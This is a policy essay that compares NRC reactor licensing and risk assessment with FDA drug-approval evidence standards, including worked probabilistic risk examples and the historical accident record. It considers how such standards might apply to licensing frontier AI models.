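This answers the legal question better than the practical one, because commissioners can follow the law and still feel pressure to license a finished plant that jobs depend on. But the two-step process has a sound physical basis. A reactor without fuel cannot melt down, so the AEC could leave some safety questions open during construction without exposing anyone to radiation from the plant.

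The reasonable assurance standard also applies to construction permits today, but the NRC makes its finding with less information. Its July 2026 proposal would go further. According to Power Magazine, it would let applicants vary the technical detail in their first safety report, provided the NRC could still make the findings it needs for a permit.

### How rules fill in the phrase

The Atomic Energy Act does not define adequate protection, so the NRC defines it mostly through detailed regulations. Travers (1999), the head of the agency's staff, explained to the commissioners in *Proposed Guidelines for Applying Risk-Informed Decisionmaking in License Amendment Reviews* that if a company complies with the regulations that apply to an issue, the NRC presumes that the public has adequate protection on that issue. The company can then show, for example, that temperatures, pressures and radiation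 doses stay below fixed limits, instead of having to argue from first principles that the plant is safe.

The presumption partly reverses the burden of proof. The company must show that it complies, but if NRC staff still think the plant is dangerous, they have to show why. Staff faced this burden at the Callaway plant in Missouri, whose owner wanted to repair steam generator tubes with a material that nobody had considered when writing the regulations. The proposed repair met the existing requirements but introduced new risks.

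Travers proposed that in such cases staff should ask the company for more information about risk. The company could decline, but the NRC would not approve the change until it had assessed the risk, and the NRC could reject the request for lack of information. He expected such cases to be rare. In a sample of about 700 licensing requests, only about 10 per cent might affect the overall calculation of a plant's risk, and he expected only a few of those to change it substantially. Numerical risk guidelines would help staff decide when to ask questions, but he did not want them to define adequate protection. That judgement also had to consider the quality of a plant's design, construction and maintenance.

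So the NRC can judge case by case, but mostly at the edges of its rules. It can also change those rules substantially while keeping the legal standard of reasonable assurance of adequate protection. In July 2026 it proposed to drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" and to rely more on explicit limits. The agency said the change would preserve that assurance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement*. Whether the public would be as safe depends on the new limits.

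Many of the older regulations assume a reactor cooled by ordinary water, so the NRC has written an alternative set, Part 53, for reactors of any type, which took effect on 29 April 2026 (NRC, 2026). *10 C.F.R. § 53.1387* still requires reasonable assurance for an operating licence, in almost the same words as the old rule.

The NRC's new rule on demonstration reactors also leaves the burden of proof on the applicant. A company that relies on a demonstration reactor must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). AI developers would struggle to list such differences between an old model and a new one, because they discover many of a model's abilities only by testing it.

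### Safety and effectiveness in drug law

Section 505(d) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets separate standards for safety and effectiveness. The FDA must refuse a drug if the company has not carried out "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether it is safe. It must also refuse if the results do not show that the drug is safe, so inconclusive results are not enough even if the company ran every test. The words "reasonably applicable" tie the requirement to the methods available at the time. When toxicologists develop a better test, the FDA can expect companies to use it without Congress amending the law.

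A drug company must supply substantial evidence that its drug is effective. Under the legal definition in FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, and must allow such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug will have the effect claimed on its label. A well-controlled study compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not. Without that comparison, a company could credit the drug when patients would have recovered anyway or felt better because they expected to.

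Every drug has side effects, so the FDA treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the use on the label. It can therefore approve a cancer drug that would be too toxic to approve for headaches. Suppose a cancer kills 60 in 100 patients without a drug and 40 in 100 with it, including 1 killed by the drug's side effects. The drug then saves 20 lives for every 100 patients treated. If a million people took the same drug for headaches, it would kill about 10,000 of them without saving any lives.

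The confidence the FDA requires also depends on the risk. A more dangerous drug may need a larger benefit and stronger evidence that the benefit is real. But in some critical settings the FDA accepts somewhat more uncertainty about effectiveness, because it must also consider the harm of rejecting or delaying a drug that works.

### One pivotal trial instead of two

A pivotal trial is designed to supply the main evidence for approving a drug. For decades the FDA generally took "substantial evidence" to mean two pivotal trials. In 1997 Congress said that one could be enough if the company also had confirmatory evidence. In 2020, more than half of 49 new medicines reached the market with a single pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive.

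In February 2026, two of the FDA's leaders made one trial the default for drug approval. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) acknowledged that requiring two successful trials instead of one cuts the chance of an inert substance passing from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. But they argued that companies no longer test substances at random, and that researchers often know what a drug does in the body and can check whether it has done it. Their example was imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on patients' blood counts. Its biology was well understood, and it was so effective that the fall in deaths was later visible in national cancer statistics.

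Prasad and Makary also noted that a second trial does not help if both have the same bad design. They would still ask for more than one trial where a drug has a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism of action", or where a trial measures only a short-term or indirect outcome. This is sensible, because scientists who understand how a drug works have an independent reason to believe a good result.

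Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that former senior FDA officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced its single-trial policy. Patricia Zettler, a specialist in FDA law, said in STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* that the agency had drawn complaints about a low bar even when it relied on single trials less often. Legal experts were also unsure whether the FDA could drop the two-trial standard altogether.

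FDA commissioner Makary lost his job in May (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Trump confirms Makary is out at FDA*). His acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, has since retreated from some policies that Makary announced in journals, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. But the FDA put the single-trial approach into draft guidance in June. The draft is not binding, and the legal definition of substantial evidence has not changed.

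Under the draft, the confirmatory evidence must substitute for a second trial. It might come from trials of similar drugs or from records of how the disease progresses without treatment. The statistical threshold can also vary. A trial may need a stronger result if there was little reason beforehand to expect the drug to work, and a weaker result may be enough if there was good reason. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the FDA could end up having to justify any demand for a second trial. If so, drug companies would gain something like the presumption that reactor owners get from complying with NRC rules.

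### How the two standards differ

Benefits can justify a drug's risks but not a reactor's. One good reason is that the patient who bears a drug's main risks also stands to gain from it, and usually takes it on a doctor's advice. People who live near a reactor bear the risk of an accident whether or not they want the electricity.

The NRC may consider cost when deciding whether to require safety measures beyond adequate protection. The FDA cannot refuse a drug because it is expensive, but the cost of producing evidence can influence how much the agency requires. Prasad and Makary estimated that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million, and cited the savings as one reason to require fewer trials.

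Neither law requires proof in the mathematical sense. A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, and no later observation can overturn it. An engineer can prove that a pipe will hold if the steel behaves as an equation predicts, but she has to test the steel to find out whether it does. Drug trials also leave some chance that an ineffective drug will appear to work. If critics reject AI licensing because nobody can prove that a model is safe, they are demanding a higher standard of proof than the NRC or the FDA requires.

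### The same words applied to AI

Suppose Congress told a new agency to license frontier AI models only with "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", and added no detailed rules. Officials could apply parts of that standard from the first day, without knowing how models fail. The developer would have to persuade the agency, and could lose its case by withholding information. If courts followed the reactor cases, neither the billion dollars a developer had already spent on training nor the cost of a necessary safeguard could justify approving a model.

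AI regulators would have much more trouble deciding how much safety is adequate and how much certainty is reasonable. A strict official could refuse every frontier model because nobody can calculate its chance of causing a catastrophe, while a lenient one could approve any model whose tests found nothing alarming. Both could claim to be following the law, so the result would depend heavily on who ran the agency and what the government wanted from it, as it did for the reactor on Lake Erie.

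The 1961 ruling would also be a risky precedent for AI because a partly trained model, unlike a half-built reactor, may already be able to cause harm. An agency that let training begin before safety questions were settled would need safeguards during training.

The drug standard would be easier to start using in some respects. A developer could run all the "reasonably applicable" tests now available, and add better ones as researchers invent them. But the FDA must also refuse a drug if the results do not show that it is safe. Under the same rule, an AI agency with weak tests would have to refuse many models or accept weak evidence. Weighing benefits against risks would make sense where the same person gets both, as when someone uses a model for medical advice. It would make less sense for a model that might help an attacker kill strangers, who are more like the neighbours of a reactor.

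Substantial evidence must also support a specific claim, a requirement that fits a general-purpose model poorly. A developer could make a narrower claim, such as that a safeguard stops a model from helping with certain weapons, and test the model with and without the safeguard. If the FDA wants extra trials for drugs with an unclear mechanism, the same reasoning would call for more testing of AI models than of a typical drug.

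An agency can open before it has all its rules. Congress opened the nuclear industry to companies in 1954. According to Power Magazine, most of the NRC's present rule on what a reactor application must contain dates from 1968, and its quality-assurance rules for nuclear plants date from 1970. An AI agency could also start by judging individual cases, publish its reasons and turn the better ones into rules.

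Congress should be cautious about copying the presumption that a company that follows the rules is safe. That presumption is reasonable for reactors because hazards that the rules do not cover are fairly rare. Such hazards would probably be common with AI, and each time the regulator's staff found one, they would have to prove that a model was dangerous even though it had passed every required test. Congress could avoid this by stating in the law that compliance is necessary for a licence but does not by itself show that a model is safe.

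## How a reactor is shown to be safe

In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that reactor designers had to recognise every accident that could release a dangerous amount of radioactive material and make each one acceptably unlikely. If an accident happened anyway, containment and distance would protect the public. Nobody had enough operating experience to calculate how unlikely an accident was. Engineers therefore analysed hypothetical accidents, using assumptions pessimistic enough to cover real accidents, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). They call this approach deterministic because it shows whether a plant would survive a given accident, regardless of how often that accident might happen.

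In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, which introduced a way to calculate the risk from a whole plant. The agency already had many deterministic rules, and it kept them. The National Academies' *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (2023) describes the newer risk calculations as an overlay on the old requirements.

### Design-basis accidents

Before the NRC will license a reactor, the applicant must show that it can withstand certain accidents, called design-basis accidents. The classic example is a large loss of coolant. Most power reactors use water under high pressure to carry heat away from the fuel. The applicant assumes that the largest pipe in this system breaks clean across and water pours out of both ends. Radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat even after the chain reaction stops, so the fuel will melt unless emergency pumps get water back into the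 core in time.

The General Design Criteria in the NRC's regulations list other accidents that the applicant must consider, such as a broken steam line or a control rod shooting out of the core. For earthquakes and floods, the designer starts with the worst on record for the area and adds a margin, because the records are short and imprecise. The criteria also require the plant to stay within its fuel's design limits during milder upsets that operators expect at least once in a plant's life, such as losing all power from the grid.

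The applicant then analyzes a design-basis accident under pessimistic assumptions. The eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements*, part of the NRC's new Part 53, allows this analysis to count only on equipment classed as safety-related and on certain actions by plant staff. The applicant has to leave out a pump without that classification, even if it might well help in a real emergency.

The older rules add the single-failure criterion. The applicant must assume that one component of a safety system fails during the accident, and show that the system still works. If cooling the core takes one emergency pump, the plant needs at least two. Several failures with a single cause count as one failure, so two pumps that depend on the same switchboard do not satisfy the criterion.

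Engineers simulate each accident with computer codes and compare the results with the fixed limits in the regulations. If the fuel's metal casing must stay below 1,200°C, for example, and the code predicts a peak of 1,000°C with one pump out of action, the design passes that test. Part 53 requires the applicant to qualify the codes for the conditions they model and to support each safety feature with analysis, tests, prototypes or operating experience. This process produces firm requirements for the equipment, which the regulations call design bases. The legal definition, quoted in *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (Pietrangelo, 1999), covers the functions a component must perform and the values that bound its design. An emergency pump might have to deliver a set number of litres a minute within a set number of seconds.

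This analysis requires a good list of accidents, but not knowledge of how often pipes break. An analyst can easily assume that the list covers more than it does. For example, a plant that survives the largest pipe break will not necessarily survive a small leak, because the pressure may stay too high for some of the emergency pumps to force water in. The analysis also stops at one failure, although two unrelated parts can break on the same day. The General Design Criteria state that they are incomplete, and they list "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements", which means backups that fail together, among the matters left for further development.

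Companies that choose Part 53 no longer have to meet the single-failure criterion. NRC's *Part 53* (2026) explains that the criterion applies regardless of how much a component matters to the overall risk. That is a fair criticism, since a designer might have to duplicate a valve that rarely fails and would do little harm if it did. But the criterion protects the public even if engineers have estimated failure rates wrongly, so a plant licensed without it depends more on the risk calculations.

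The NRC's July 2026 proposal would move the older rules in the same direction. Power Magazine reports that it would define "design basis event" to focus on "credible, realistic risks" and let applicants propose alternatives to fixed numerical limits. An applicant could also replace the standard control-rod accident with one that suits its design. Officials need at least a rough idea of an accident's frequency to decide whether it is credible, so failure data would start to influence the list of design basis events. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

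### Defence in depth

Analysts may still leave an accident off the list or get the physics wrong. The main safeguard against such mistakes is defence in depth, which means having several independent layers of protection so that no single failure harms the public.

Designers first try to prevent accidents. The General Design Criteria call for high-quality parts and generous margins. They also require a core designed so that if the reaction suddenly speeds up, the immediate physical effects tend to slow it down again.

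If something goes wrong anyway, instruments must detect it and start the safety systems automatically. The plant needs two independent systems for controlling the reaction. They must work on different principles, and one must use control rods. The protection system must also fail safely. If it loses electrical power, for instance, the reactor should shut down. Emergency cooling then removes the remaining heat. It can run on power from the grid or from supplies at the plant, and either source must be enough on its own.

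In an ordinary US reactor, three physical barriers hold the radioactive material in: the metal casing around the fuel, the steel vessel and pipes that contain the cooling water, and the containment, a massive reinforced concrete structure. The containment must stay essentially leak-tight for as long as an accident requires.

Some developers of advanced reactors want to leave out the concrete containment, which is expensive. They argue that their reactors hold less radioactive material or use fuel that can survive much higher temperatures. Part 53 lets them rely on a "functional containment", a barrier or set of barriers that effectively keeps the material from escaping. The National Academies say that such claims need data and analysis. A concrete shell would still be there if the designers were wrong about the fuel, so an applicant who leaves it out should have particularly strong evidence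 of how the fuel behaves.

If the barriers leak, distance from the reactor reduces the dose people receive. Lecture notes from 2006 by MIT's Department of Nuclear Science and Engineering describe the older siting criteria, which require a zone of low population around the plant. The zone must be large enough that a person standing at its outer edge while the whole radioactive cloud passed would receive no more than 25 rem to the body, five times what a US nuclear worker may normally receive in a year. The nearest large population centre must be at least a third farther from the reactor than that edge.

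Part 53 offers an alternative that could allow a reactor inside a town of more than 25,000 people, based on a comparison of the risks and benefits to society. Traditionally, a reactor's usefulness has had no bearing on whether it is safe enough. The plant would still have to provide adequate protection.

The outermost layer is the emergency plan, under which officials may tell residents to stay indoors or leave. The NRC must have reasonable assurance that the people responsible can and will carry out adequate protective measures. Its July 2026 proposal would keep that test but let every reactor applicant scale the planning to the plant's hazards. A hasty evacuation can itself kill people, which is one reason for restraint.

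Engineers can justify most of these layers without accident statistics. They have to know how much pressure the containment must withstand, but not how often it will have to do so. Without numbers, however, they cannot tell whether the layers are sufficient or how likely one event is to defeat several of them.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

A probabilistic risk assessment calculates the frequency of accidents from the failure rates of parts and the ways failures combine. The analyst starts with an event that disturbs the plant and draws an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. Each path ends with the plant safe or the core damaged.

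Suppose a plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. It has two diesel generators, either of which can run the emergency cooling, and each fails with probability 0.05 when needed. If both fail, there is a 0.1 chance that nobody restores power in time to save the core. All these figures are illustrative.

To find the 0.05, the analyst draws a fault tree, which works backwards from a system's failure to the faults that could cause it. A diesel might fail to start (0.02), break down while running (0.02) or be out of service for repairs (0.01). Any one of these is enough, and because the probabilities are small the analyst can simply add them, giving 0.05. The plant loses all emergency power only if both diesels fail. If the failures are independent, the analyst multiplies:

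0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

The event tree then has three paths:

| After outside power is lost | Calculation | Times per million years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one diesel works | 0.03 × 0.9975 | 29,925 | Safe |
| Both fail, but power returns in time | 0.03 × 0.0025 × 0.9 | 67.5 | Safe |
| Both fail, and power returns too late | 0.03 × 0.0025 × 0.1 | 7.5 | Core damage |

The analyst calculates this plant's figure of 7.5 in a million per year by combining events that are common enough to count, such as power cuts and diesel generators that failed to start. Under the rule of three, supporting so low a figure from the accident record alone would take hundreds of thousands of accident-free reactor-years. A risk assessment avoids the need for such a long record, but it works only if the analyst has combined the events correctly.

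A full assessment repeats the exercise for many starting events, including pipe breaks, fires and earthquakes, and adds up every path that ends in core damage. Some also estimate how the containment would behave, how much radioactive material would escape and how many people it would harm.

### Common-cause failure

The multiplication above assumed that the two diesels fail independently. But both engines may draw on the same batch of contaminated fuel, or the same mechanic may have made the same mistake on each. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason.

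Suppose that 10 per cent of diesel failures have a shared cause that disables both machines. Each diesel still fails with probability 0.05, but that now consists of 0.045 for faults of its own and 0.005 for shared ones. The chance of losing both is roughly

0.005 + (0.045 × 0.045) ≈ 0.007

and the frequency of core damage becomes

0.03 × 0.007 × 0.1 ≈ 0.000021

or about 21 in a million per year. That is nearly three times the earlier answer, although neither diesel has become any less reliable.

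Adding a third diesel would cut the frequency only from 21 to about 15 in a million if the shared causes disable all three machines. If all failures were independent, it would cut the frequency from 7.5 to about 0.4 in a million. A completely different kind of backup would help far more, provided it had no weakness in common with the diesels. Even if it failed one time in ten, twice as often as a diesel, it would cut the frequency from 21 to about 2 in a million.

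NRC rules reflect this. The General Design Criteria call for protection systems to use components that work on different principles, as far as practical. Some plants also have an extra power source for blackouts. eCFR's *§ 50.2 Definitions* requires this source to have "minimum potential for common mode failure" with the grid and the emergency supplies, and to stay disconnected from them normally, which makes it less likely that one electrical fault will disable all three.

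The 10 per cent in the example is the hardest figure to estimate. Operators see many single diesel failures but far fewer double ones, so an analyst has less evidence about shared causes than about almost anything else in the calculation. The accuracy of the result also depends on whether the analyst has thought of the shared causes, or has seen enough double failures to allow for those nobody thought of.

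### The 1986 safety goals

A regulator can make little use of an accident frequency until it has decided what frequency is acceptable. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island urged the NRC to explain more clearly how safe reactors should be. In 1986 the NRC's commissioners adopted two general goals. The first is that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual. The second is that their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other viable ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

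The commissioners also set two numerical objectives:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

For example, if other accidents kill 5 in every 10,000 people a year, the first objective allows an extra risk of 5 in 10 million. The commissioners chose 0.1 per cent because they thought it low enough that a plant's neighbours would have no special reason to worry. That choice is reasonable, but it could not have been derived from engineering data.

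Both objectives limit the risk to an individual, so they are the same whether a plant has 100 neighbours or 100,000. The final numerical objectives omit two parts of the trial goals that the NRC's advisory committee proposed in 1980: a limit on the total number of deaths, and extra weight for rare accidents that kill many people at once.

Calculating how a broken pump affects a neighbour's risk of cancer takes many steps, so the NRC uses two working limits that an analyst can apply to the plant itself. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) describes them as surrogates for the health objectives. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A large early release, one big enough and soon enough to kill people nearby before they can get away, should happen less than once in 100,000 years. The second limit is ten times stricter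 because the containment should fail in no more than one in ten core-damage accidents.

If a large early release gave a nearby resident a 3 per cent chance of dying, a release frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year would mean a yearly risk of 3 in 10 million, which is within the health objective of 5 in 10 million calculated above. The limits are less reassuring for a whole industry than for one plant, because a hundred reactors that only just met the core-damage limit would together have about one core-damage accident a century.

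In the blackout example, one uncertain input can determine whether the plant meets a safety standard. In 1985 the advisory committee supported the principle that no single type of accident should contribute more than about a tenth of the risk an objective allows. A tenth of the core damage limit is 10 in a million per year. The plant meets that standard, at 7.5 in a million, if its diesels fail independently, but not if a tenth of the failures have a shared cause. Real accidents provide only a rough check on such estimates because core damage is so rare.

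The NRC also tried to limit the frequency of any "large release" of radioactive material to one in a million per year, and spent several years trying to define the term. In 1993 its staff found that the limit would be far stricter than the health objectives it was meant to serve, whatever definition they used, and the commissioners let them stop the work.

### What the goals leave out

A reactor owner must comply with the NRC's regulations even if the owner's calculations show a very low risk. The safety goals do not replace those regulations, and the 1986 policy barred their use as the sole basis for a licensing decision. In 1990 the commissioners added that risk calculations were still too uncertain for the numerical objectives to serve as licensing standards. Travers (2000) described the goals as "something to strive to attain" in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*.

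Part 53 gives the numbers more legal weight. NRC staff wanted to require applicants to show that they met the 1986 health objectives, but the commissioners refused, according to White. Under the final rule, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, an applicant must instead use comprehensive measures of risk and meet objectives that the NRC finds acceptable. The rule can therefore cover designs to which "core damage" hardly applies, such as reactors with liquid fuel. It also gives the applicant a say in how the NRC measures the plant's risk.

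The goals exclude sabotage because in 1986 the commissioners saw no basis for measuring the risk. A diesel that fails one time in twenty fails by chance, but a saboteur would disable both diesels on purpose and might wait for a storm to bring down the power lines first, so multiplying the three probabilities would be meaningless. According to NRC's *Item A-29*, the agency treated protection against sabotage as a matter of physical security, such as guards and fences, rather than a requirement for plant design. Part 53 now requires designers to consider safety and security together, which can make an attack harder without an estimate of its probability. Using an AI model to attack a power grid is also deliberate, so it resembles sabotage more than equipment failure.

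### What the method takes as given

Risk assessment depends on physics that engineers understand. They know how fast the fuel's heat declines after shutdown and how steel weakens as it heats up, and they can test many of these effects separately without endangering anyone. They know less about what happens once a core starts to melt. The 1986 policy listed the progress of a meltdown and the resulting strain on the containment among the major uncertainties, because there was little experience of severe accidents. Estimates of core damage are therefore more reliable than estimates of what follows it.

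The method also needs recorded failure rates. For a new plant, the analyst can take them from similar pumps, valves and diesels that have run for years elsewhere. The method works less well for accidents caused by software, which does not wear out like a pump, or by poor management, which is hard to express as a failure rate. In 1990 the commissioners accepted that how well a plant is run is a vital part of its safety and a major source of uncertainty in the calculations.

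Finally, the analyst needs a fixed design, because an event tree describes one particular arrangement of equipment. Even the general rules depend on the type of reactor. A 2002 NRC report concluded that only slightly more than half of the General Design Criteria could apply to reactors not cooled by ordinary water. Part 53 requires owners to update their risk evaluations at least every five years to reflect changes to the plant.

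When an owner asks to amend an operating licence, the NRC considers whether the change would make a known accident significantly more likely or more severe, significantly reduce a margin of safety, or create the possibility of a new kind of accident. If it would do any of these, opponents can normally get a hearing before the change takes effect. The NRC can judge this because it has a detailed description of the existing plant and an analysis of the accidents that could happen there.

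## How well reactor risk estimates have held up

The AEC licensed the first commercial reactors without a reliable figure for how often they would have accidents. In 1957 it estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. It tried to soften this by guessing that such an accident would happen once in every 100,000 to 1 billion years of reactor operation. According to *NRC historian details 'safe enough' reactor debate* (Behr, 2021), the people who made the estimate admitted that nobody knew whether those odds were realistic. The top of the range was 10,000 times the bottom, so the range was little help in deciding whether to license a plant.

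Reactors then grew in size faster than operators gained experience running them. In 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered Oyster Creek, a 515-megawatt plant. By the time it started up in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors, most between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. Walker writes that in the late 1960s operators still had experience only with reactors of up to about 200 megawatts. A bigger core gives off more heat after shutdown, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. In 1967 an AEC task force accepted that a molten core could break through the containment if emergency cooling failed. Public safety now depended heavily on cooling systems that engineers had hardly tested.

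### The dispute over emergency cooling

The AEC had planned a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s to study what happens when a core loses its coolant. The project ran late, partly because the agency diverted safety research money to fast breeder reactors. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers preparing for it ran small preliminary tests on an electrically heated mock core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a power reactor's core. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 per cent of the emergency coolant ran out through the same break without reaching the core.

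The engineers had not expected the result, so it cast doubt on their methods for predicting how a full-sized system would behave. The tests did not show that real emergency cooling would fail, because the mock-up differed from a real plant in more than size.

The AEC tried to keep the tests from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that in effect limited the heat a reactor could produce, forcing some plants to run at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists called the rules vague, and some scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared the group's doubts.

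The hearings that followed began in early 1972 and took up 135 days over a year and a half, producing more than 22,000 pages of transcripts. The hearings led to small but important changes in the rules and damaged the AEC's reputation. The dispute exposed how much the agency relied on calculations it had not yet checked by experiment.

### WASH-1400 and the Lewis review

In 1972 the AEC also commissioned Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to lead a study of how likely a severe accident was. In March 1975, before he had finished, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was checking for air leaks with a lighted candle. The candle ignited the insulation around electrical cables that served the control room and the safety systems. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, a clear case of common-cause failure.

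The NRC published the final Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) in October 1975. Rasmussen's team concluded that nuclear accidents posed a very small risk compared with fires, dam failures, air crashes and earthquakes. Erdmann, Leverenz and Lellouche (1981) report in their paper *WASH-1400* that the team put the margin of error for early deaths at a factor of five either way on the probability and four on the number of victims.

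The NRC asked an outside group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In their 1978 *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues found the method sound but the error bounds "greatly understated". They blamed a shortage of data, the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures, and some poor statistics. They also doubted that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added as little to the total risk as the study claimed.

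Reviewers of Rasmussen's study could not tell whether its estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low. His team had probably underestimated failures that disable several systems at once, but they had also given plant staff no credit for improvising during an accident, as the staff at Browns Ferry had done. If an analyst puts the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per year, and is right within a factor of five, the true figure lies between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000. If the margin is really a factor of 50, the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 400 to 1 in a million, and the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the plant is safe enough.

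Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* gave a more favourable assessment. It compared the Lewis review with earlier ones by the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, and estimated that the Reactor Safety Study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high. But it also estimated that the error bars were 13 times too narrow, so the two sides largely agreed on the main criticism.

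Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis group, went further than his colleagues and doubted that analysts could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than operating experience alone could establish. This is a serious objection because the main reason for doing the calculation is to estimate risks that the accident record is too limited to establish.

The group also criticised the NRC for neglecting the study's useful findings. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks, minor upsets and human error as important sources of risk, but the agency's research and regulation did not reflect this. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's executive summary.

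### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let the reactor's cooling water escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and cut its flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment held. Walker cites one estimate that only about 15 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor.

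The NRC and the industry had concentrated on large pipe breaks. The Three Mile Island accident combined a small leak with human error, two of the weaknesses that Rasmussen's team had pointed out. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had compiled the reports and passed on the lesson. The NRC had the power to act on this evidence before the accident.

Afterwards, the NRC set up an office to study operating data from all plants. It tightened the rules on training and testing operators, promoted simulators and better control rooms, and stationed at least two inspectors at each site. It also paid for studies of small leaks and of how damaged fuel behaves.

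At Chernobyl in 1986, operators turned off the safety systems for a test and lost control of a reactor that had no containment building. The NRC could learn only a limited amount from the accident because the reactor's design was so different from American ones. The 2011 Fukushima accident was more informative about risk calculations. A tsunami disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup diesel generators, and three cores melted. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, uses a deliberately naive calculation to show how assuming independent failures can understate risk. If each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about 1 in 85 billion. The plant's safety assessments had wrongly assumed that the backup generators were independent, and had also misjudged the tsunami risk.

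### Experience against the goal

The NRC's working limit for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. By 17 January 2026 the world's power reactors had run for 20,551 reactor-years, according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. A fleet that only just met the limit would have damaged about two cores in that time. Raju lists eight damaged cores in six accidents at commercial plants up to the end of 2012. Assuming there have been none since, the rates are:

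| Events counted | Number | One event per |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged cores | 8 | 2,570 reactor-years |
| Separate accidents | 6 | 3,430 reactor-years |
| Damaged cores, severe accidents only | 5 | 4,110 reactor-years |
| Separate accidents, severe only | 3 | 6,850 reactor-years |

The actual rate has been about four times the limit if each damaged core is counted, and about three times if each accident is counted. Accidents are the better basis for a statistical test because the three cores at Fukushima did not fail independently. If the true rate had always been 1 in 10,000, the chance of six or more accidents would be about 2 per cent, which is fairly strong evidence that the world's reactors, taken together, did not meet the limit.

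But the evidence depends on the three smaller accidents. Two were at Saint-Laurent in France, where one melted 50 kilograms of fuel, and the third was at Greifswald in East Germany. If only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima count, the chance of seeing at least three accidents is about one in three, so the total is not very surprising. The record would look worse if it included experimental plants, which Raju leaves out, such as the Fermi 1 fast breeder, which had a core-damage accident in 1966.

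The comparison is also a little unfair to the NRC, because five of the six accidents happened outside the United States, at plants that never had to meet the agency's goals. Five of the six also happened before 1990. Operators have since changed their plants, and by the early 2000s analysts estimated the core damage frequency of US reactors at one per 20,000 to 50,000 reactor-years, according to Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* But old designs are still running. About half of the 417 reactors operating in July 2026 were at least 40 years old, according to the IAEA's *Age Distribution*.

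The operating record since Fukushima is too short to show whether the core damage rate is as low as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The world's reactors ran for about 5,300 reactor-years from the end of 2012 to January 2026. If no core was damaged in that time, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 1,800 per reactor-year. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, or roughly seventy years with a fleet of today's size.

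Accidents are so rare that researchers disagree even about whether the industry has become safer. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no evidence, depending on the database, that the industry had learned from past accidents. But Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* reports that costly accidents became substantially less frequent after Chernobyl, then continued at a fairly constant rate. That analysis included many accidents that did not damage a core, which gave it more data but made it a less direct measure of meltdowns.

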